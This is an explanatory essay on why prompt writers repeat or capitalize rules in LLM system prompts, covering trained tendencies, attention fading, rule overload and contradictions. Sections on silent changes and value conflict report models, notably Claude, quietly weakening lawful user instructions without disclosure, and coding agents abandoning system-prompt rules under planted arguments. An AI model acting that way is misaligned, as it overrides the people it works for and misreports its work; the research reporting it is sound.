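# Repeated and capitalized instructions in AI prompts: whether they work and what they reveal about training

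## What are people doing when they repeat or capitalize an instruction?

Companies that build products on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, direct those models mainly through written instructions in ordinary language. When a model keeps breaking a rule, the people who write the instructions often repeat the rule, capitalize it or attach a threat. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used both repetition and capitals in a short note that its image tool once added to conversations. After the software tidied up a user's request and produced the image, it appended the note for the model to read. The chat window did not show the note, but anyone could find it with the browser's web inspector.

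According to the note, GPT-4o, the model then in use, had returned one image. Next came the commands "From now on, do not say or show ANYTHING" and "Please end this turn now", both repeated after the words "I repeat". The note then prohibited summarizing the image or asking a follow-up question, and finished with an order to end the turn and do nothing else. Of these eight commands, three were to end the turn, two were to stay silent, and one each prohibited summarizing, asking and doing anything else. The software founder and writer Drew Breunig (2026) also counts eight in *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, and he explains the repetition by the model's habit of keeping the conversation going, which OpenAI had trained into it.

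That habit suited most uses of ChatGPT. Someone who asks about a tax form may well want an explanation and an offer of further help. But when ChatGPT generates an image, the same habit adds a paragraph about a picture the user can already see.

### What a prompt can and cannot change

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine which piece of text it is likely to produce next. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to make the right prediction more likely. The resulting model can continate almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant. In the next stage, called post-training, developers use examples and rewards to teach it how an assistant should behave. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question,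 and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. In another, a second model compares the answers according to a written principle.

This process also produces habits that nobody planned. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of the Claude models at Anthropic, gave an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Some of the people who compare answers may care a great deal about semicolons. Their choices go into the data with everyone else's, and a colleague who looked through the comparisons later would not see why people preferred one answer. Thousands of such preferences add up to trained tendencies, which are what a model does unless instructed otherwise.

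A model's weights are usually fixed by the time a product reaches the public. The deployer, the person or company that offers the model to users, then directs the model through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. The system prompt is part of the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt and tools and carries out its actions. OpenAI's image note also came from the harness, but it arrived mid-conversation. Directing a model with written instructions like these, without changing its weights, is called steering.

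AI Engineer's *Context engineering* explains that a prompt changes the model's computation for a single call but not its weights, because the model only reads the prompt. A rule therefore makes some outputs more likely only while the harness keeps supplying it. If the deployer deletes the rule, the trained tendency returns on the next call.

Deployers accept this weakness because prompts are easy to change. Askell called the system prompt a less robust but faster way of solving problems, and described using it to patch faults found in a finished model. An instruction added to correct one observed fault is a prompt patch. In her example, Claude had picked up a habit during training of starting nearly every answer with "Certainly". She wrote a rule against that word and several others, because the model would otherwise have replaced "Certainly" with another affirmation. Anthropic later reduced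 the habit through training and removed the rule.

### Capitals, forceful words, threats and repetition

Discussions of insistent prompts tend to lump together four devices. Capitals, forceful wording, and threats or bribes are forms of emphasis, which adds pressure to a rule without changing what it requires. The fourth device is repeating the rule.

Capital letters can be the only emphasis in an instruction. The publisher Tim O'Reilly describes a pair of slides from a talk by Breunig, showing a customer-support prompt that Breunig invented for the talk. The prompt begins as a plain request to sort tickets into categories. A few weeks later it contains the line "REFUND REQUESTS ARE NOT BILLING", which would be an ordinary statement of fact in lower case.

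Instructions can be forceful without capitals. The search instructions for Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, include the sentence "It is critical that Claude avoids regurgitating content from web sources". Askell's account of her own practice suggests that such wording may be meant to make a behavior rarer rather than to prohibit it absolutely. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that she did not mind if Claude sometimes opened with "Sure", and that she wrote "never, ever" so that it would do so perhaps a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30. Those percentages were figures of speech, not measurements, but she was choosing her words for their effect on the compliance rate, the share of responses that obey a rule when it applies.

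The best-known threats date from 2023, when developers were struggling to get chatbots to return clean JSON, a strict text format that other software can read. Chatbots often put a friendly sentence before the JSON, which broke the program waiting for the data. Developers tried commands in capitals, threats and promises of bribes, and many eventually wrote code to extract the JSON from the reply. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls a prompt by Riley Goodside that made correct output a matter of life or death the most iconic attempt.

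Training and constrained decoding ended that struggle, not harsher threats. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that its GPT-4 model of June 2023 matched complex JSON specifications in under 40% of tests. A newer model, trained to understand such specifications, reached 93%, though some of the gain may reflect general improvement, since the two models were more than a year apart. To fix the remaining failures, OpenAI used constrained decoding. Before the model produces each piece of text, the software works out which pieces would keep the output valid and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This raised the score to 100%. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists among the benefits that developers no longer need "strongly worded prompts" to get consistent formatting.

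Rule repetition means stating the same rule more than once within a prompt. It differs from sending the whole prompt twice, which doesn't single out any rule. A leaked system prompt for Anthropic's Fable model restates one copyright rule six times by Breunig's count, in sections from "search_instructions" to "critical_reminders". O'Reilly finds at least seven occurrences of a limit of fifteen quoted words, in several variants. The totals presumably differ because anyone counting repetitions, including in a study, has to decide how much the wording can change before it becomes a different rule.

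Real prompts often combine these devices. One line in the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, begins "IMPORTANT: You must NEVER generate or guess URLs", which uses both capitals and forceful wording. If a model obeys a line like that more often than a mild one, that result alone doesn't establish whether the capitals or the wording caused the difference.

### Fighting the weights

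Breunig calls the problem behind such prompts "fighting the weights". His most recent definition, in *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026), covers cases where a model fails to do what someone asks because the request works against its training. He distinguishes this from ignorance. A model that has never seen a certain output format can often learn it from a few examples in the prompt. Breunig considers it worse when training has rewarded the opposite of what the prompt's author wants, because the examples then have to overcome an established habit.

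Four of his seven signs concern the model: it makes the same mistake no matter how the author rewords the instruction, admits the mistake and then repeats it, seems to ignore examples, or gets about 90% of the way and no further. The other three concern the author, who starts repeating instructions, typing in capitals, and threatening or pleading.

Breunig wrote the list for developers, who can observe all seven signs because they have the model in front of them. An outsider reading a leaked prompt can't see that rewording failed, that the model admitted a mistake and then repeated it, or that progress stalled just short of success. Breunig therefore makes a milder claim about other people's prompts, saying that if one contains repetition and capitals, there is "a good chance" that its author was fighting the weights. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026), written with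 a co-author, applies this reading to programming assistants and reports repeated rules and stern warnings in several companies' products.

The programmer Simon Willison had already proposed a broader version of the idea in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025). He wrote that a warning sign hints that somebody once did something extremely stupid, and that a system prompt can often be read similarly, as a list of "the things the model used to do" before its maker forbade them. His comparison applies to any corrective rule, whether or not it is emphasized. One of his examples is a ban on opening an answer by calling the question great or fascinating. It appears once, without capitals, at the end of the published Claude 4 prompt, and he reads it as an attempt to reduce the flattery common in language models. Breunig reads repetition and emphasis more specifically, as signs that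 a fault persisted despite instructions because training had put it there.

Willison also compared the Claude 4 prompt with its predecessor, which told the model to count letters one at a time and to quote the conditions of a puzzle before answering it. Anthropic dropped both instructions. When Willison asked the new model how many times R occurs in "strawberry", it answered correctly. But when he gave it a riddle about a surgeon whom the text plainly identifies as the boy's father, it concluded that the boy must have two fathers. Putting the old instruction back did not help. These trials were informal, but they are enough to show that the removal of an instruction is poor evidence that the model no longer has the fault it addressed.

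### From a repeated rule to a claim about training

The argument from a repeated rule to a conclusion about training runs as follows.

1. The prompt repeats a rule.
2. So a plain statement of the rule failed.
3. So the model has a contrary tendency.
4. So the goals of training and the goals of deployment differ.

Each step can fail. A prompt writer can repeat a rule before anything has gone wrong, particularly where a single breach would be expensive. A company that fears copyright lawsuits, for example, has reason to state the rule six times even if the model nearly always obeys the first statement. We can't tell from OpenAI's image note whether one polite command came first. A researcher could test directly whether one command is enough by running an ablation, which means removing part of a prompt and measuring what changes. In this case, the researcher would delete seven of the eight commands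 and count how often the model still talks.

When a plain statement fails, the cause may be how it was written or inserted rather than the model's tendencies. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Integrating Custom Image Generation with ChatGPT*, a programmer describes building a similar image feature. In a hidden note, he calmly explained that the images were already visible and that download links were unnecessary, yet the model sometimes pasted the image link into its reply. A trained habit could explain this, but the note also had two flaws. He had inserted it as though the model had written it, which another forum member found odd, and he never explicitly told the model not to embed the image. Either flaw might account for the lapses.

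Another part of the same prompt can also pull the model away from an instruction. The programming tool Cursor instructs a model to call its changes "edits" and not "patches". In *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), the software company nilenso guesses that "patches" leaks in from the instructions for a tool named apply_patch. If so, the harness created the problem that the rule corrects. The article presents all its explanations as conjectures, made without any record of why the prompt writers added the lines.

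The final step fails for a different reason, which is that training can produce a tendency nobody intended. Cursor tells its own model, Composer, that it is not GPT-4, Grok, Gemini or Claude. nilenso suspects that models of this kind repeat the names of famous assistants because those names are frequent in their training data. Askell described the "Certainly" habit as an artifact of training, and Anthropic removed it once it could. In such cases the rule does mark a gap between what training produced and what the deployer wanted, but the model's trainers wanted the same thing as the deployer. OpenAI's image note fits the fourth step better, since the company had deliberately rewarded talkativeness, but even there talkativeness caused a conflict in only one feature of a product that otherwise depended on it.

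## When does training win over a written rule?

Before producing each token (a word or part of one), a language model scores every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. Trained tendencies and written rules both change those scores. For instance, Claude's habit of opening with "Certainly" raised that word's score, and Askell's rule against it lowered the score. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

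### A sketch in log odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log odds, which are zero for an even chance, positive for anything likelier and negative for anything less likely. On this scale, separate influences can simply be added up:

log odds of obeying = trained tendency + rule + emphasis

If the total is x, the probability of obeying is 1 / (1 + e^−x). Suppose a plain rule adds 2.5 to x and emphasis adds another 0.5. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a model.

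| Trained tendency | No rule | Plain rule | Rule with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0) | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| Contrary (−3) | 5% | 38% | 50% |
| Strongly contrary (−6) | 0.2% | 3% | 5% |

A neutral model almost always follows the rule, but a model trained toward the opposite behavior disobeys the same rule most of the time. Emphasis adds 12 percentage points in the second row but only two or three in the others, because the curve is steepest around 50% and nearly flat at the top. Getting from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4 in log-odds, almost as much as the plain rule adds. That would fit Breunig's observation that a model instructed against its training often gets about 90% of the way and no further.

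The sketch treats each response as a single decision. That suits a rule about the opening word, but a ban on commas has to hold wherever a comma would fit. If a model independently avoids the comma 99% of the time at each of 100 such places, only about 37% of its responses will contain no commas.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive the same kind of sum from probability theory. The log odds that a model adopts a persona equal its initial leaning plus the evidence in the prompt. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, by showing it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, for example as a narcissist. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then rapidly around the halfway mark, and then leveled off. In held-out settings, the formula's predictions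 correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The result supports the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show how much a written rule adds to the sum, because the researchers varied only examples and the model's internal activity.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested a very narrow kind of written rule. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. He had first measured how likely the model was to give each word without the ban. The model broke the ban in 5% of its answers when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

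Rana's results also show where the sketch is too simple, since the same ban did not always have the same effect. Among the prompts with the strongest pull, the model initially gave the forbidden word a probability of about 0.93 whether or not it went on to obey. The ban reduced this to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures, which in the units of the sketch is a push of roughly 4 in one group and 1 in the other. Part of this difference arises because a failure is by definition a case where the word stayed likely. In 27% of failures the ban made the word more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the word. The two groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation, so the instruction seems to take effect late or not at all.

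### When two instructions conflict

A deployer's rule can also lose to another instruction, and training influences which one the model follows. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules they wrote, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. Given only one rule of a pair, every model complied at least 94% of the time on average. When the researchers put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model. The models could follow either rule alone, so inability to follow the rules can't explain that range.

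For comparison, the researchers also put both rules in the user's message. Google's Gemma-4-31B followed the system prompt far more often than its choices in this comparison would predict, as a deployer would hope. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed it less often than predicted, so placing a rule in the system prompt seems to have made them less likely to follow it.

Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest figure, 10%. To look for a reason, Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had produced any of its answer, and trained simple classifiers to predict from it which rule would win. The best classifier was 97% accurate. Another classifier, given only the pair of rules, their placement and the style of wording, reached 80%, since models tend to follow some constraints more often than others, regardless of who sets them. The internal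 activity therefore contained information about the outcome beyond those features of the prompt.

The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one layer. On four of the conflicts, this raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The model could evidently follow the system prompt in these conflicts, though it rarely did so unaided. However, adding the pattern that best separated the two outcomes barely changed the model's behavior, so being able to predict a failure from internal activity does not by itself locate the cause. The experiment covered only one model, and all the rules concerned format, wording or style.

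### Rules that oppose a model's values

Most of those rules concerned neutral choices, such as whether a list has bullets or numbers. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) varied whether a rule agreed with what a model had learned. They told 13 models to answer every question with a fixed sentence, then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to have given the opposite sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed in 87% of trials when the required sentence matched its training, as with "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round". When the researchers swapped the two sentences, so that it had to say that it hated being helpful or that the earth was flat, it obeyed in 6%.

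This design probably exaggerates the effect of training, because swapping the sentences makes training favor the opposing examples instead of the rule. The gap averaged 12 percentage points across the models but varied between them. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed nearly every time regardless of the sentence, and Gemma-3 27B usually followed the earlier turns, so neither could show a large gap. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's average compliance on the fixed sentences from 17% to about 65%. But Hermes-4 70B sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote the wrong one.

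*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting. It tested coding agents, which are models that write and edit software over many steps with little supervision. The researchers gave an agent a rule in its system prompt and 12 programming tasks in random order, and repeated each experiment ten times. The rules came in three pairs of opposites, which set privacy against the usefulness of data, security against convenience, and security against speed. They tested each rule with and without text in the project's files that argued for the opposite value.

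OpenAI's GPT-5 mini obeyed an instruction to leave user records unanonymized when the files contained no arguments against it, but broke it almost every time once they contained arguments for privacy. With arguments for security in the files, its violations of a rule that put speed ahead of a security check rose from none on the first task to 100% by the ninth. It followed rules that favored security much more consistently, despite arguments for convenience or speed. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 also abandoned rules that opposed privacy or favored convenience, but it mostly followed the rule that favored speed. Unlike both, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule when the files contained arguments for usefulness.

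A contrary tendency alone was often not enough to break a rule. GPT-5 mini followed its rule about user records until other text reinforced the tendency, so a deployer who tested the rule in a project without that text would have found no problem. Still, some of the asymmetry may come from the arguments, because a case for protecting customers' data may be more persuasive than a case for exposing it. A human engineer might hesitate for the same reason.

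Not every violation in the study reflected a preference. GPT-5 mini and Grok sometimes failed to write passwords into the code as instructed, even when they had no reason not to. Saebo and colleagues used another model to look for deliberate violations. It found none in these cases, and they suggest that the agents may simply have failed to carry out the instruction.

### Silent changes: failed steering or intended caution?

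Models also depart from instructions when nobody has planted an argument against following them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models the same 145 business requests (2,175 runs) and counted how often a model weakened or altered an instruction without telling the user. The requests were lawful and clear, such as a request to draft payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 altered or weakened instructions this way in 42.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the 13 models from outside the Claude family averaged 5.8%.

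AlShikh is the chief technology officer and a co-founder of Writer, which competes with Anthropic by selling its own language models to businesses. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but they depend on a judgment about when an edit weakens an instruction, and a stricter or looser standard could change the rates considerably.

The two Claude models differed most from the other models in law, human resources, healthcare and finance. They silently changed 70.8% of legal requests, compared with 19.9% for the other models, and about two thirds of requests in the other three fields, compared with 5% to 7%. A badly drafted document in any of these fields can harm someone who never saw the conversation, so a developer might well train a model to be careful there. If Anthropic did, some of the overrides of users' instructions may reflect caution that it intended.

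Intended caution would not explain why the model makes changes without telling the user, though. A careful model could refuse, or write what the user asked for and list its objections separately, which is the standard AlShikh applies. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's overrides over four turns, the model admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. Those admissions are weak evidence of why it made the changes, since repeating an accusation may be enough to make a model agree with it.

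One company's complaint suggests that a cautious model can still make mistakes. In the Taiwanese news report *AI 助理遭控暗中修改程式碼 開發者促建立拒絕任務機制*, 葉 (2026) reports that the matchmaking service Keeper asked Claude to help evaluate its members' preferences. Keeper's chief executive said that Claude apparently removed preferences about skin color and marked the field as protected, without a clear warning. About 6.5% of the profiles that described a preferred appearance lost whole entries. Nearly a quarter of the discarded entries also contained unrelated traits, such as hair color or build.

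A developer might defend removing skin color as a safeguard against discrimination. Removing hair color would be harder to defend and looks more like a side effect. If Keeper now added a capitalized rule against altering preferences, an outsider couldn't tell from the prompt which removal had led to the rule. But only the removal of skin color could reflect a real disagreement between Anthropic and Keeper about how the model should behave.

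### Obeying the rule at the expense of the answer

A model can also obey a rule and still give a worse answer because of its training. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven models 40 requests for explanations, advice or analysis, each with and without a small restriction. Six of the eight restrictions banned a single feature, such as commas, colons, bullet points or the word "the", and the other two each combined two of these bans. The models ranged from small open ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

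The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time. But when other language models compared the answers side by side, they rated the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge. Ten human evaluators found losses of similar size in the three models they checked. Only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers also appeared in the restricted ones, so the missing material was not just padding.

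Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think post-training ties a model's knowledge to a few answer formats. A thorough answer might rely on an introduction, a numbered list and sentences with many commas. If an instruction bans part of that format, the model gives a short answer instead of presenting the same material another way.

Their best evidence is that the same models, before post-training, showed only small and inconsistent changes under the bans, from a gain of 7% to a loss of 11%. The researchers also had three of the post-trained models answer freely and then rewrite the answer to satisfy the ban. Llama and Mistral kept more than 90% of the original length when rewriting, compared with about half when they had to obey the ban from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%. So the models could mostly write long answers under the bans, but did not do so when the ban came with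 the question.

The rewriting test has a weakness. The rewrite request explicitly told the model to stay comprehensive, but the original prompt did not, so some of the recovery may come from that extra instruction. A model might also take a ban on commas as a hint that the user wants something short and plain. Asking for a comprehensive answer in the original prompt too would show how much of the loss a deployer could avoid by adding one sentence.

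The researchers also tested a rule much like Askell's patch against "Certainly". When they banned conversational openings, Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 on average and lost 40% of their comprehensiveness. Llama-3.1-8B's answers lost about 18%. Both are small models, and Claude may react quite differently, but the result suggests that a patch shouldn't be judged only by whether the unwanted word disappears. Even a general quality check may miss the damage. When a judge scored Llama's answers one at a time, it found an average drop of 3.5% under the bans, compared with 23% when it saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together.

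### Missing training and contrary training

Breunig distinguishes between a model that never learned the required behavior (missing training) and one that learned the opposite (contrary training). The two are hard to tell apart from failures alone because they can produce the same compliance rate.

In the log-odds sketch, contrary training is a negative number, which a strong enough instruction can offset. Missing ability is better represented as a ceiling on compliance. Suppose a model has no tendency against an unfamiliar format but gets it right only 41% of the time when it tries. A plain rule makes it try 92% of the time, so it complies in about 38% of responses, the same rate as a fully capable model with a contrary tendency of −3. Emphasis would raise the capable model to 50% but the less capable one only to 39%.

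A clear improvement from emphasis therefore suggests that the model already had the ability. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the model could either lack the ability or have a very strong contrary tendency. In the sketch, a capable model with a tendency of −6 gains only about two points from emphasis.

When a model breaks a rule, its success at the underlying task is also informative, up to a point. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out everyday tasks with software tools, includes tasks that a reference model could solve until instructions about how to behave were added. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent did the task correctly and broke only an instruction. That figure partly reflects the design, because for some tasks the benchmark kept adding instructions until the reference model failed. The figure also doesn't prove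 that the agents could have followed the extra rules. But different models broke different kinds of instruction, as one would expect if their training had left them with different habits.

A more direct approach is to ask for the required behavior in a setting where the habit has less influence, as the rewriting test did. Llama kept its full length when it rewrote an answer without commas, so it had the ability but hadn't used it. Qwen kept 79% of its length when it rewrote answers without the word "the", but only 40% when it rewrote them without commas. Qwen's trouble avoiding commas therefore seems to have two causes: a habit of stopping early and a real difficulty writing at length without them.

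Reversing the rule is another way to tell a trained preference from a general difficulty with following rules, and Saebo and colleagues did this in their experiments. An agent that followed pro-security rules but broke the opposite ones could clearly follow some rules about security. If it had broken both kinds equally often, a general difficulty would have been the more likely explanation.

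## What else makes a model miss a rule?

A model can break a rule even when its training didn't work against it. The prompt's author sees a reply that ignores the instruction in either case, and may respond by repeating the rule or putting it in capitals. There are at least five other possible causes. The instruction's influence can fade as the text grows, the prompt can contain too many rules or contradictory ones, earlier replies can set a contrary example, and whether the model follows the rule can depend on the exact wording.

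### Fading attention

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before producing each token, the model assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 100%. If the model weighted all tokens equally, a 50-token instruction would have half the total weight after the model had written 50 more tokens, 5% after 950 and 1% after 4,950. The instruction stays in the text, but its share shrinks because the same total is spread over more tokens.

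Real models weight tokens very unequally, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how fast a prompt's effect fades in practice. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal activity at matching points in the passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With an exponent of −0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when t grows tenfold. Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually vanish in a broad class of models, but the proof gives no useful prediction at the lengths measured.

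Xiang then boosted attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the length of the text, to offset the prompt's shrinking share. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a very small research model, this lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost applied to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53, which suggests that much of the fading comes from dilution. But boosting attention to the prompt also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16%.

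To see whether extra attention also improves compliance, Xiang told two small Qwen2.5 models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. With a boost half as strong, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the model with 0.5 billion weights. The 1.5-billion model started at 84% and reached between 94% and 100%. In eight-turn conversations with a user writing in English, the larger model answered only in French in 78% of conversations without a boost and 84% to 91% with one. Xiang ran only 32 conversations per condition and treats that difference as a trend.

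A constant boost in attention to the instruction worked about as well as one that increased as the text got longer. The French tests therefore show that these models gave the instruction too little attention, but not that the decline in attention over time was the main problem.

The boost also made the larger model write about the instruction itself. It did so in the second half of 56% to 69% of outputs, up from 19%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, later turns showed no increase.

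An instruction to write in French is probably easy to keep following even as its influence fades, because French text makes more French likely. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier given only the generated text could still identify the prompt's language about four times in five, but it could no longer detect a changed detail or genre. A ban on ending replies with offers of further help leaves no such trace in the text as the model writes, so following it may depend much more on attention to the original instruction.

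Larger models also benefit from extra attention. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) tested a method called SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A user marks part of the prompt and sets a target share of attention, which was 10% in most of the tests. Whenever the marked text falls below the target, the software multiplies its attention weights by the target divided by the current share, then rescales all the attention weights to add up to 100%. With a 10% target, a passage with 2% of the attention has its weights multiplied by five and ends up with about 9%.

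SpotLight raised the share of replies that obeyed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 45% to 54%. The prompts were single requests with one to three checkable instructions, not long conversations, so an instruction can evidently get too little attention from the start.

Accuracy also fell as conversations grew longer. Over five turns, it dropped by 18% on average without SpotLight and by 9% with it. Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried repeating the instructions at every turn, which any deployer can do. This reduced the loss from about 20% to about 5%.

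Too much attention caused new errors. At an extreme setting, one model's reply became incoherent. In another test, the system prompt told models to refuse questions on harmful topics. Raising the attention target made them refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded dangerous. SpotLight also did not improve compliance with requirements such as being helpful or supportive.

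Neither study measured whether capitals or forceful words attract attention, so the results don't show that emphasis works like SpotLight. They also don't rule out that a trained habit contributed to any particular failure. In the log-odds sketch, more attention would increase the rule's contribution, which could overcome a trained habit as well as compensate for fading. The timing of a failure is a better clue to its cause. If a model obeys a rule in its first few replies and breaks it later, one plain statement of the rule was enough to overcome its default behavior at the start.

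### Too many rules

A model can also miss a rule because the prompt contains many others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. A program checked every rule, and the main measure was the share of essays that obeyed all of them.

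| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 0.6% |

No model produced a single perfect essay at 120 or 160 rules.

Some of this decline is arithmetic, because small chances of failure add up over many rules. But the models did worse than arithmetic would predict. With ten rules, Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 94% of its essays, which corresponds to about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, it should have written a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules, but it did so only 24% of the time. Eliav found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five rules that appeared in every prompt. The models had usually obeyed those five in a short list, so adding other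 rules made the models break them.

Someone who looks only at the broken rule can easily overlook the effect of having many rules. Suppose a model with 80 rules gets the closing sentence wrong. The prompt's writer might conclude that training had taught the model to end differently, although the same model would have ended correctly with ten rules. If the writer then emphasizes the closing sentence, the model might get it right but miss the paragraph count instead. Eliav did not test emphasis or repetition, so this possible effect of emphasis is a guess.

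The collapse occurred whether the rules came as formatted lists, plain lines, prose or a table. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed average compliance per rule by up to 8.7 percentage points at 160 rules, but the move helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. When Gemini Flash received 40 or more rules in prose or a table, its reply often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like its private check of the rules.

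Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt when it reaches about 40 simultaneous rules, for instance by splitting them across steps or checking the output afterwards. That threshold is rough, because Sonnet 5 already failed a quarter of the time at 20 rules, and many rules in a real system prompt apply only to certain requests and so never apply at the same time. Eliav had not yet tested whether splitting the rules restores compliance. Still, the results support the warning in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) that adding instructions gives little assurance that a model will follow them.

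### Contradictory rules

Long lists also make conflicts between rules more likely. Even in Eliav's essays, fitting in dozens of required words must have made the word limit harder to meet. Two rules can also directly contradict each other, and then the model has to break one of them.

Such conflicts occur in commercial products. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the February 2026 prompts of three programming assistants: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code's prompt was the longest, at 1,490 lines compared with 298 and 245. Mason divided it into 56 blocks, compared pairs of blocks that covered the same subject, and found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions.

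All four involved TodoWrite, which Claude Code uses to keep a list of its tasks. The general instructions were to use it "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", but the instructions for saving a set of code changes and for proposing the changes to colleagues were to "NEVER" use it. Mason suggests that different teams wrote these parts, or that Anthropic added them at different times.

The ban covers only two situations, so a careful reader might treat it as an exception to the general rule. If the model does too, nothing goes wrong. But if it sometimes opens its task list while saving changes, the emphatic order elsewhere in the prompt is probably the cause. Someone who saw only the capitalized ban could easily mistake it for evidence that training had made the model overuse task lists.

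Other conflicts are harder to spot because no two sentences contradict each other. In Claude Code's planning mode, the prompt restricted the tools that edit files, while a general rule prohibited changing files through the command line. Each rule made sense alone, but together they left the model no approved way to edit files.

The analysis also found 13 cases in which Claude Code's prompt stated the same requirement in two or three places with small differences. For example, the rule that the model must read a file before editing it appeared in the general instructions and again in the descriptions of two tools. This repetition may only mean that whoever wrote each part wanted it to be complete. But it also creates a risk, because someone could revise one copy and forget the others.

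For all three prompts, Mason also had other language models read the text and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings. This second search is weaker evidence because, as Mason acknowledged in an October 2026 correction, nobody had recorded a human verdict on each finding. One finding did match a real fault in Gemini CLI, which could lose a user's saved preferences when it shortened a long conversation. Google later patched the symptom.

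Mason analyzed the text of the prompts without running the assistants, so the study can't show how often the contradictions cause failures. The experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that models would differ in which rule they followed. Emphasis might change which rule a model follows, but the model would still break the other. In the TodoWrite example, both rules already have capitals. Limiting the general rule to the situations where it should apply would remove the conflict.

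### Contrary examples in the conversation

Sometimes a rule conflicts with the model's own earlier replies. Language models learn to continue patterns, so if a model has broken a rule several times in a conversation, the most likely continuation may be to break it again.

Camassa and Shiller's planted replies, which the previous section used to study trained values, also show that models usually copy the examples even when training favors the instructed answer. When the instruction was to answer every question with "The earth is round" and the planted replies said that it was flat, the 13 models followed the instruction in only 33% of trials on average. When the required sentence was "I love being helpful", they followed it in 32%.

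Averaged over all the fixed sentences, nearly every model followed the instruction at a high rate after one planted reply, but after three, only six of the 13 followed it more than half the time. The instruction also moved further back as the examples accumulated, so fading attention may have contributed over 50 turns, but it can hardly explain such a sharp drop after three short exchanges.

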